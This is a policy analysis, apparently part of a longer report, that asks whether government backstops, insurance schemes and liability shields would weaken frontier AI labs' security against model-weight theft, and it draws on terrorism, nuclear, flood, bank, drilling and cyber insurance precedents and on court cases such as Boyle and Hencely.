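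The next day David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said America had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* quotes the exchange). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote. Unnamed officials told reporters that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

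OpenAI did want some public money. In October it had asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres and to offer grants and loan guarantees to makers of electrical equipment (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*, 2025).

Everyone in this dispute was discussing a financing backstop, which repays lenders if a company can't. Nobody proposed a breach backstop, which covers the harm from a theft, so the exchange is poor evidence of what labs expect after one. A federal loan guarantee could still cover some losses from a theft, because it would repay the lenders if the theft bankrupted the lab. A bank lending a lab $10 billion of its own money might ask how well the lab guards its models, but it would have little reason to ask if the government guaranteed the loan.

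Three weeks before the dispute, Altman came closer to the question of accidents in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort," Altman replied, citing the large effect he expected AI to have on the economy. He added that he didn't want the government to write the companies' insurance policies.

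#### Whether a refusal is believable

Sacks's promise not to rescue a lab is easy to make before a crisis, and a later president could break it. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht describes how OpenAI's deals across the economy had begun to make a leading developer's failure feel unthinkable. In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) sees no parallel with the banks, because failure is a normal part of the technology business.

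Albergotti and Sacks make a good argument that the government has little reason to save a lab from ordinary bankruptcy if its customers can move to another. The argument is weaker after a theft, because a surviving rival can't retrieve the stolen model. The government would also find it hard to refuse help to a hospital or power company attacked with that model.

But government relief for victims, such as a hospital, would not reduce the lab's own $50 billion loss unless it also cancelled a debt that the lab would otherwise owe them. Even a rescue of the lab may not protect the people who decide how much it spends on security. If the government kept the models running but wiped out the shareholders' investment and dismissed the managers, both groups would have nearly as much to fear from a theft as they would without a rescue.

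### Private insurers as regulators

Some researchers think insurance could make labs more careful. The most detailed case comes from Cristian Trout, a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks. The company would benefit from the policies Trout recommends, though Trout states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the company did not fund the research.

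Trout accepts that insurance causes moral hazard. But an insurer that must pay for accidents also has reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, set safety rules, charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash. If such efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes, insurance makes the public safer.

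Insurance can make companies more careful only if they were taking too little care to begin with. Trout argues that this is true of frontier AI labs, because they may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe), are racing for customers and have overconfident founders. A judgment-proof lab won't choose to insure against debts it could never pay, so the government would have to require it to buy cover.

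Trout would apply that requirement only to a few major developers, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover all of these developers, because competing insurers tend to underprice risk to win business and seldom cooperate on safety research. A lab could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the lab itself owns, because the lab would still bear the risk.

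Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, which its customers own together. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) develops this idea, with labs reviewing one another's incidents and pooling their research. If five labs shared the cost of covering half of a $50 billion loss from theft, the robbed lab would lose $30 billion and each of the others $5 billion. Each lab would therefore have a strong reason to check the others' security, although labs might not want competitors to see their weak points.

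Even a perfectly run mutual would not solve the main problem, which is that labs don't pay for the harm they cause others. The five labs together would still lose only $50 billion, so the best standard for them would be the same $782 million that an uninsured lab chooses for itself. They would require more only if the law made them pay for harm to others. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability is generally unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause.

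#### Whether anyone can price the risk

Cyber insurance is the obvious test, and its record is discouraging. In *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan expected insurers to overcome moral hazard by offering lower premiums for better security. They had some reason to expect this, because one of the first policies against hackers, sold in 1998, required customers to buy a security assessment and monitoring.

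About two decades later, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* concluded that the cyber insurance market had matured without a way to verify its customers' security. Insurers can't tell whether companies have the AI controls they claim to have, so they can't price moral hazard. CSIS was writing mostly about the many businesses that use AI, but an insurer with only five labs to watch could afford to station inspectors at each.

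A government that covered a lab's losses would have very little data for setting a premium, because no one has a record of past thefts. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would produce a number, but it is easier to estimate what an attack would cost than how likely it is.

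Theft by a state is a particularly hard case for private insurers. Trout says that insurers can reduce accidents but "will never replace the police". A stolen model involves both a careless lab and a deliberate attacker. A private insurer could judge the lab's precautions, but it would know far less than the NSA about the attacker, because much of that information is classified.

### The government as insurer of last resort

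Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure losses that no private insurer could pay, and charge for the cover. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk to the public. Trout argues that since the government will probably have to help after a disaster anyway, it should at least collect money and demand care beforehand.

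In the spending model, a fee equal to the expected harm to others would lead a lab to choose the best level of security for society. A lab that spent $782 million on security would owe $1.8 billion a year, but raising its spending to $1.243 billion would cut the fee to $180 million. The 90 per cent match described earlier achieves the same security but costs the public $1.119 billion a year, while the fee brings money in.

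The fee works only if it falls when a lab becomes more secure. A flat charge of $1.8 billion would leave the lab's spending at $782 million, because extra security would not reduce the charge. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower them only by building a smaller plant.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the labs, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If experts predict on average that 15 per cent of them will call a theft likely, but 30 per cent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

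The method is attractive for security because a lab can report how likely it thinks a theft is without revealing where its defences are weak. But a lab also has a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring each lab's answers when setting that lab's fee and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber the labs. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The proposal risks repeating the mistake of the nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing used in training, and the sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. A lab could lower that fee by training a smaller model, but not by vetting its staff better. To reward security, the survey would have to cover each lab separately, and outside experts would need to know a good deal about each lab's defences.

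Some of the money would go back into safety research. If several labs contributed to the same project, the government would add more than if one lab gave the whole sum. Under the usual formula, four labs giving $1 million each would produce a $16 million project, while a single lab giving $4 million would get no public money. This favours research that is useful to every lab, which a single company has the least reason to fund.

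Trout also wants the law to hold only the developers liable, and wants the programme to expire or shift more of the risk to them over time. Ending it could be difficult because the labs would by then have built their businesses around the cover. Trout concedes that the government is also judgment-proof for the very worst outcomes, since it could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe that destroyed the state. The fee could still make such a catastrophe less likely.

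If nobody can price the risk well enough, the government could offer a backstop that requires particular security measures instead of charging risk-based premiums. This is one of the options for comparison in a research project described in *Cristian Trout*, a page from the training programme MATS. The government would then need inspectors who could tell whether a lab had carried out the measures, but it would no longer have to estimate the chance of a theft.

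## Evidence from terrorism, nuclear, flood and bank guarantees

In the spending model, a government that covers half of a lab's losses doubles the chance of theft. No lab has had such cover, so nobody can check the prediction directly. But governments have covered losses for property owners, nuclear plants, households and banks for decades. Banks took more risk as a result, while American nuclear plants became safer even though the law capped their liability. The difference seems to depend largely on whether someone with money or authority at stake can see how careful the covered party is and withdraw the cover.

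### Terrorism: a backstop behind private insurers

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Congress feared construction would stall without insurance and passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

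Under the Act the government insures the insurers, not the buildings. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), which the Treasury owes Congress every two years, describes who pays at each layer:

- An insurer pays all of its losses up to a deductible, which is 20 per cent of the premiums it earned the year before on the kinds of insurance in the programme.
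- Above the deductible the Treasury pays 80 per cent and the insurer 20 per cent, provided that the year's attacks cost the whole industry at least $200 million.
- Neither pays for losses beyond $100 billion in a year.
- The Treasury can then recover its money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums loses $3 billion in an attack. It pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the rest, or $1.4 billion in all, and the Treasury pays $1.6 billion. If that were the industry's only loss, the Treasury would have to collect 140 per cent of its payment, or $2.24 billion, from policyholders across the country, including those who had never bought terrorism cover.

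Insurers keep a large stake under this design. Their eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so their deductibles total about $65 billion. That is more than the September 2001 attacks cost them in today's money, although the hardest-hit insurers in a similar attack would still exceed their own deductibles. A private insurer would often pay the full cost of an attack on a single building, so it has good reason to ask about barriers and guards.

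Terrorism premiums give a building's owner little reason to pay for better protection. Terrorism cover has made up only one to two per cent of premiums since 2003, so an owner who pays $1 million a year for insurance pays perhaps $20,000 of it for terrorism. Even if better protection halved that charge, the owner would save $10,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one guard. The surcharge after an attack doesn't reward care either, because owners pay it whether or not they were careful.

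Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, weaken the design further. A captive with $10 million of premiums has a deductible of only $2 million. If an attack cost it $500 million, it would pay about $102 million and the Treasury about $398 million, with no outside insurer having inspected anything. In the Treasury's models of large attacks, captives recover proportionally more than other insurers, which the Federal Insurance Office attributes mainly to their low deductibles. A lab with its own captive could get the same advantage from a similar backstop.

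It is still unclear whether the Act made owners protect their buildings less. Congress asked the Treasury to answer six questions in its report, on matters such as price and availability, but none about precautions. The Treasury concludes that the programme works, meaning that businesses can buy terrorism insurance at a low and steady price. Claims could have provided evidence about precautions, but the Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the Act.

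#### When less protection might be better

Some economists think a fall in owners' precautions could be a benefit. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2004), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that governments subsidise terrorism insurance partly to discourage owners from protecting themselves. Fortifying one building can lead terrorists to attack a weaker one, and visible caution can harm national prestige if it looks like giving in. If owners ignore these effects, they buy too much protection, which subsidised insurance corrects.

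For labs, the argument depends on how often a thief who fails at one lab succeeds at another. In the earlier example, a theft does $500 billion of harm, of which the lab bears $50 billion. A measure that cuts the lab's chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $500 million to the lab. It is worth $5 billion to society if the thief gives up, but nothing if the thief always steals an equally good model elsewhere. The lab would overvalue the measure only if more than nine in ten of the thefts it prevented happened at another lab instead.

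That is possible if several labs have similar models and weak defences, but unlikely if one lab is well ahead or the measure also protects other labs. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's argument is therefore a weak reason for insuring labs cheaply.

Lakdawalla and Talley found a liability rule that would give potential terrorist targets the right incentives, but it often made unlikely defendants pay unlikely plaintiffs, and they doubted that courts could adopt it. They preferred a public insurance pool shared by the potential targets, with direct compensation for victims.

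#### Taking back some of the risk

Congress set up the terrorism programme for three years and has renewed it four times, using the renewals to return some of the risk to insurers. At first, industry losses didn't have to reach a minimum before the programme paid. Congress set a minimum of $50 million for 2006 and raised it in stages to $200 million by 2020. A temporary backstop can therefore shrink even if it doesn't end.

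Ending the programme looks much harder. It expires at the end of 2027, and the Treasury warns that even a short lapse could disrupt insurance markets and delay building projects. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it, according to APPA (2026), a trade association for public power companies. Senators offered their version, which would run to the end of 2034, as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill.

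### Nuclear power: a liability cap with many inspectors

American utilities wanted affordable insurance against a large accident before they would build reactors, and private insurers wouldn't provide enough. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers covered the first $60 million of harm to the public, the government covered the next $500 million, and the operator owed nothing beyond that.

Congress later replaced the government's money with the industry's. The first layer is now $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Above that, operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. This cap on their liability is the part of the guarantee that still helps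 operators.

#### What the cap is worth

In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They used the premiums insurers charged for smaller losses to infer the odds of losses too large for anyone to insure. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million.

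Estimates of what the liability cap is worth can easily differ tenfold because accidents are so rare. If an accident would cost $100 billion more than the cap and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, the cap is worth $1 million a year to the operator. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $10 million a year. Too few accidents have happened to show which of these odds is closer to the truth. An estimate of what a guarantee against model theft is worth would have the same weakness, with even less history to draw on.

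Neither estimate measures how much less care operators took. A liability cap can be worth a great deal to a company even if it doesn't change how the company runs its plant.

#### Why operators still took care

The cap protects an operator from claims by the public, but not from the loss of its own plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the clean-up cost about $1 billion, but the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The owner also permanently lost the income from the reactor. To avoid such losses, an operator had to prevent the same accidents that threatened its neighbours.

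The second layer gives operators a reason to watch each other. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at a rival's plant, and could also expect regulators and voters to turn against its own reactors. Within months of Three Mile Island, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site and gives it a confidential rating. A mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves considers these ratings when it sets premiums.

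American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of insurance, also inspects plants and can add a surcharge to a plant's premium after a visit. Trout notes that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's reports and with the institute's private safety index, which suggests that the inspectors can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

The insurers also judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government estimate was once in 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident about every 4 years, and the government's implies one every 200. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But the pool also protected itself by limiting its cover, which has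 barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, which is a stronger step than any insurer can take. It closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The industry's institute then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

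American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The liability cap was in force throughout, so it didn't prevent plants from becoming safer. It's impossible to tell from these figures whether plants would have improved faster without the cap. The figures also can't separate the effects of insurers, other operators and the regulator, because all three became stricter after the same accident.

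A lab would bear a smaller share of the harm from a theft than a nuclear operator bears from a meltdown, which destroys the operator's reactor. A thief who copies a model leaves the lab's copy working. A lab is also harder to inspect, because its attackers look for faults that nobody has found, whereas inspectors can check a reactor's pumps and training records for the faults that cause accidents. Even at nuclear plants, the rules leave defence against enemy states to the government.

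### Floods: an insurer that finds it hard to charge more

Private money covers nuclear losses up to the cap. The National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968, puts much less private money at risk. Private companies sell most of the policies and handle the claims, but the federal government bears the losses, so a company that sells a policy on a badly protected house doesn't pay when the house floods.

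A town can join the flood insurance programme only if it enforces building rules, such as putting the lowest floor of a new house above the expected flood level. But the owners of many older houses pay subsidised premiums, so they save less by making their houses safer. Suppose flooding costs an average of $4,000 a year at one house and the owner pays 40 per cent of that, or $1,600, in premiums. Raising the house would cut the average loss to $1,000 and the premium to $400. If the work costs $2,000 a year in loan payments, that is less than the $3,000 reduction in flood losses but more than the $1,200 the owner would save, so the owner leaves the house as it is.

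Congress has struggled to correct this. It passed a law in 2012 to phase out many of the subsidies, but undid much of it in 2014 after homeowners complained. In 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt to the Treasury. The programme began to price each house by its own risk in 2021, but the law still limits how fast most premiums can rise. Flood risk is easier to assess than a lab's security, since a surveyor can measure the height of a floor. Even so, the government often lacked the votes to charge more when it had the information to do so.

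#### Disaster grants

The same households may also get a federal grant after a flood, whether or not they are insured. In 2018, Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky tested whether these grants lead people to buy less insurance. Frequently flooded places receive more grants and also have more reason to insure, so simple comparisons can mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in aid that came from politics rather than damage.

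They found that when the average grant in an area rose by a dollar, the average cover people bought afterwards fell by several dollars. Households mostly kept their policies but insured their homes for less. Government loans to flood victims had no clear effect, presumably because people have to repay them.

The response is strikingly large, given that the grants are usually far too small to rebuild a house. People may expect more help than they will get. A lab could make the same mistake about a rescue, and carry too little insurance because the government has helped someone else before.

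Households that buy less insurance don't necessarily take fewer precautions. In 2017, Paul Hudson and colleagues compared insured and uninsured households in Germany and the United States, and found that the insured had often done at least as much to prepare for floods. Cautious people tend to both buy insurance and take precautions, which can hide any carelessness that insurance causes. The evidence that aid displaces insurance is therefore stronger than the evidence that aid or insurance makes people careless.

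### Banks: guarantees that depend on supervision

Economists have studied bank guarantees more than any other kind. Deposit insurance guarantees that savers will get their money back if their bank fails. It prevents panics, because savers no longer need to rush to withdraw, but it also means they stop caring how the bank uses their money.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, funded by $95 million from insured depositors and $5 million from its owners. It can make a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $20 million. If the bet succeeds, the owners gain $20 million. If it fails, they lose their $5 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $15 million. The bet breaks even on average, but the owners gain an average of $7.5 million and the insurer loses the same amount. The bet becomes more attractive to the owners as their stake shrinks.

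American savings banks behaved much like this in the 1980s. Many lost most of their owners' money when interest rates rose. Congress and the regulators then let them stay open and enter riskier businesses, and insured deposits kept coming in. The clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache looked for the same effect in data from 61 countries for 1980 to 1997. They reported in 2002 that banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, particularly where the cover was generous, where the government ran the scheme and where banks could set their own interest rates. The effect was weaker in countries with strong legal systems and good regulation.

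Countries choose whether to insure deposits, and those with shaky banks may be more likely to do it. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to allow for this, but a comparison between countries can't rule out that it explains their result. Germany provides cleaner evidence. In 2001 the European Commission made Germany agree to end the state guarantees behind its public savings banks. Reint Gropp and colleagues found in 2014 that after the banks lost their guarantees, they stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. The banks had evidently taken some risks because the state would cover the losses.

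Guarantees can also make banks safer in a crisis. Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu found in 2014 that banks in countries with generous deposit insurance took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis but were safer during it. Better supervision reduced the harm before the crisis. A guarantee for AI labs has no clear equivalent benefit, because a loss of customer confidence in a lab doesn't make an attempt to steal its model more likely to succeed.

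Supervision also has limits. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, about nine-tenths of deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. The government covered them all to prevent a wider panic. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had seen some of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. The shareholders lost their investment and the chief executive lost his job, so the rescue still left a penalty for running the bank badly. But the depositors, who might have demanded more care, learned that the government might waive the limit in a crisis.

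### Texas drillers: the experiment in reverse

The moral hazard argument implies that people should take more care when they bear more of their own losses. In Texas, a small oil or gas driller could abandon a leaking well and go bankrupt, leaving the state to plug it. In 2001 the legislature tried to shift more of that cost to drillers by requiring each of them to post a bond or similar security. Under a bond, a surety company promises to pay if the driller doesn't, and can then try to recover the money from the driller.

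Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what followed. Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, and the state had assigned the renewal months. Boomhower could therefore compare drillers that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't yet need them. The paper's *Online Appendix* gives these results:

- Companies leaving the industry had abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month. After the rule, they abandoned about three.
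- Violations of the rules that protect water fell by 22 to 24 per cent for each lease that a company operated.
- Well blowouts fell by about 69 per cent, after allowing for the amount of drilling.
- About 16 per cent of companies left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with about 10 per cent in a normal year.

The smallest companies changed most. Among the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left that year, up from 17 per cent the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. Violations by large drillers also hardly changed. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the paper, explains that sureties base their prices on a driller's finances and safety record. The drillers with the worst records left, and larger companies with better records took over much of their production. The rule therefore worked partly by changing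 which companies drilled, as well as how carefully they drilled.

The evidence is strong for abandoned wells, and the number of companies leaving did not jump in neighbouring Louisiana at the same time. The evidence is weaker for blowouts, because Boomhower could count them only for the whole state and could not link them reliably to individual drillers.

The bonds were also small. In Texas, a driller with up to ten wells needed only a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, a lawyer's account of the state's rules. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to pay the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Texas still had 10,029 abandoned wells in August 2025, according to the Texas Railroad Commission's *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report*.

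Companies have also found a way to avoid the liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, 2026) show that American producers often transfer their least profitable wells to companies with lower revenues. The wells keep producing similar amounts, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

A frontier lab looks more like a large driller because it has a valuable business to lose. But the $200 billion lab in the earlier example would still be judgment-proof, and no surety could cover the rest of the harm. The Texas bonds suggest that even partial cover can help if the surety checks its customers first, although a surety can check for an unplugged well much more easily than for a spy. A lab might also copy the producers and put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the rules also held the parent company liable.

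### Cyber insurance and the proposed federal backstop

Of these markets, cyber insurance covers the risk most similar to the theft of a model. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) describes a popular hope among policymakers that insurers will collect information about breaches and use it to tell customers how much to spend on security.

When ransomware attacks surged from 2019, insurers raised prices, tightened their standards for accepting customers and narrowed cover. By 2022 they had largely adapted, according to the Federal Insurance Office. They also set much lower limits for extortion than for other losses, and even lower limits for the ransom itself, so a customer that pays a large ransom often bears part of it. In 2025 insurers paid $139 million in ransoms on 2,198 claims, or about $63,000 each.

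This doesn't prove that customers became more secure. Insurers track their loss ratio, which is the claims they pay as a share of premiums. If an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims, its ratio is 70 per cent. Raising the premium to $140 cuts the ratio to 50 per cent, even if the customer has done nothing to improve its security. Narrower cover has a similar effect.

Trout argues from these ratios that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the industry's ratio was only 32 per cent, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent staff home to poorly protected computers. But Trout accepts that sound prices across the whole market are little evidence that an insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones. A lab's insurer would need that ability, which CSIS found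 missing.

#### Where the backstop stands

Private insurers increasingly exclude attacks by foreign states from their policies or cover them only within tight limits. The terrorism programme covers cyberattacks, but it would be unlikely to cover a stolen model. The Treasury can certify an attack only if it was violent or dangerous, caused damage in the United States and aimed to coerce the public or the government, and a spy who secretly copies a file is not trying to coerce anyone.

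The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, asked the Treasury in May to recommend a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses (FDD 2026). It argued that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the risk that companies want to insure. An energy insurer and an association of building owners also supported a separate programme. State insurance regulators replied that cyber insurance doesn't have the kind of shortage that followed September 2001, and an insurers' association said that private companies were already developing solutions.

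In its June report the Treasury did not take up the proposal. It said catastrophic cyber losses needed further evaluation, and it is working with the National Science Foundation on plans for two research centres that would help insurers model such losses. Even FDD's programme might not help a lab much, because it would focus on risks that insurers already cover, and insurers are steadily excluding attacks by states.

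### Who can see the care, and who can withdraw the cover

The table compares the cases by who can observe precautions and who can act on what they see. The last column covers only evidence on precautions, which is often weaker than evidence on prices or on who buys insurance.

| Case | Who can see how careful the covered party is | Who can withdraw cover or stop the activity | What happened to precautions | Strength of evidence |
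|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism insurance | Private insurers | Insurers can refuse a customer, but must offer terrorism cover to those they accept | Unknown | Very weak |
| Nuclear liability cap | Insurers, other operators and the regulator | Insurers can refuse cover and the regulator can close the plant | Safety improved under the cap | Moderate, with no comparison group |
| Flood insurance | Local officials and the federal programme | Congress, which seldom does | No clear fall, though aid led people to buy less insurance | Mixed |
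| Deposit insurance | Bank supervisors | Supervisors can close the bank | Banks took more risk, especially under weak supervision | Strong |
| Texas drilling bonds | Surety companies | Surety companies | Small drillers improved or left | Strong |
| Cyber insurance | Private insurers, imperfectly | Insurers, at renewal | Unclear | Weak |

A government that guaranteed a lab's losses could have the NSA test the lab's precautions with mock attacks, but acting on the results would be harder. No federal agency licenses frontier labs, so none could close one the way the nuclear regulator closed the Peach Bottom power plant. The government could cancel the guarantee instead, but unless it kept the decision secret, foreign intelligence services would learn which lab was easiest to steal from.

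## Who answers for a breach at a publicly protected lab

Government help with security can make a lab less afraid of a breach, even if the government pays none of the lab's losses, if it lets the lab share the blame. A court might excuse a lab that had followed a government security plan. Voters and Congress might blame the agency that helped defend the lab. The lab's managers might come to see foreign spies as the government's problem.

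### Where a company's duty ends

American nuclear law divides responsibility for defending reactors between companies and the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1967 rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13) does not require a company applying for a reactor licence to include measures meant specifically to stop attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Regulators adopted the rule after an objector argued that two planned reactors near Miami were within easy reach of Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld it the following year.

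Operators still have to guard their nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its security requirements on how vulnerable the plants are and what an attack could do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. A partly secret standard, the design-basis threat, describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. In 2003 the commission called this the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. In 2007 it declined to add a deliberate aircraft crash to the standard, leaving defense against one to the armed forces and airport security.

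Companies can influence which threats they must defend against. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had dropped some weapons from a draft of the design-basis threat after the industry objected. The auditors warned that the standard could seem to depend on what companies were willing to defend against rather than on what terrorists might use.

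The government could divide responsibility for AI labs in a similar way, using RAND's levels. Labs might have to stop every attacker up to SL3 or SL4, while the government defended against the most capable states. Anthropic's security standard already excludes those states. But no agency yet defends labs' networks the way the armed forces defend American airspace. If the government copied the nuclear rule without providing that defense, nobody would be responsible for stopping the attackers who most worry advocates of public funding.

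The nuclear rule sets the conditions for an operator's licence and does not itself block lawsuits. Other parts of nuclear law do more to protect operators. The Price-Anderson Act caps what they owe, and its definition of public liability excludes claims arising from an act of war. In litigation over Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court held that federal limits on radioactive releases set the standard of care, so an operator that kept within them had not been negligent.

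If courts treated a government security plan in the same way, the plan would become a ceiling as well as a floor. Take the lab worth $200 billion from the spending model, and suppose the plan requires $900 million of security a year:

- If the lab is liable for harm to others and has no special defence, it spends $1.060 billion and the chance of theft is 0.1 per cent.
- If following the plan is a complete defence, the lab spends exactly $900 million and the chance of theft is 0.22 per cent.
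- If the lab was never liable for harm to others, it spends $782 million whether or not the defence exists, and the chance of theft is 0.4 per cent.

A legal shield can therefore improve security when a lab must meet a demanding security plan to get it, but only if the lab would otherwise risk being held liable in court.

### Following the government's instructions

A company that builds what the government ordered has a stronger defence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) concerned a Marine co-pilot who survived a helicopter crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect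 if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading safety against combat performance, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. Suppliers would also pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government through higher prices. The Court added the third condition because a supplier might otherwise hide a danger rather than risk losing the contract, since it would face no penalty for staying silent.

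A lab might try this defence if it had followed a government security plan and a thief still got in. Its chances would depend heavily on how detailed the plan was. The Court gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The maker can fill that order and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so it stays liable for leaving the feature out. An instruction to reach SL4 by whatever means the lab prefers resembles that order, while an instruction to keep the weights on one type of computer in one building is closer to the helicopter hatch.

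How the government paid would also matter. The Court contrasted Sikorsky's case with an earlier one, in which a county had received a federal grant for its airport. The county ran a garbage dump next door that allegedly attracted the birds that caused a plane crash, and the Court held that state law governed whether the victims could sue. A lab with a security grant looks more like the county than like Sikorsky. A lab that sells the Pentagon a model built and guarded to the Pentagon's specifications has a better claim to the defence, although lower courts disagree about whether it extends beyond military equipment.

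Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that the government's approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect. He also pointed out that the defence covers even a blatant flaw, as long as the supplier missed it. The third condition gives a company a reason to report known dangers but not to look for more, so a lab that relied on the defence could be safer in court if it had done less of its own testing.

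The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) is closer to the case of a spy at a lab. Fluor, a military contractor, hired an Afghan man to work at an American base under a military programme that required contractors to hire local people. He was a Taliban operative, and his suicide bomb killed five people and wounded 17. A wounded soldier, Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for supervising the bomber badly.

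In April the Court ruled 6–3 that *Boyle* did not block the lawsuit, because Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026) explains that contractors generally have this protection only for conduct the government requested. If a government plan required two people to approve any access to the weights and a lab let one person do it, the lab could not expect *Boyle* to protect it from a lawsuit.

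The three dissenting justices warned that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and lead courts to judge the military's decisions. A lawsuit over stolen weights would raise the same problems. The lab would want to show what the NSA had tested and missed, and the government would want to keep that secret. Federal courts let the government withhold evidence that would reveal state secrets, so a victim with a good case might be unable to prove it.

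### Approval before anything goes wrong

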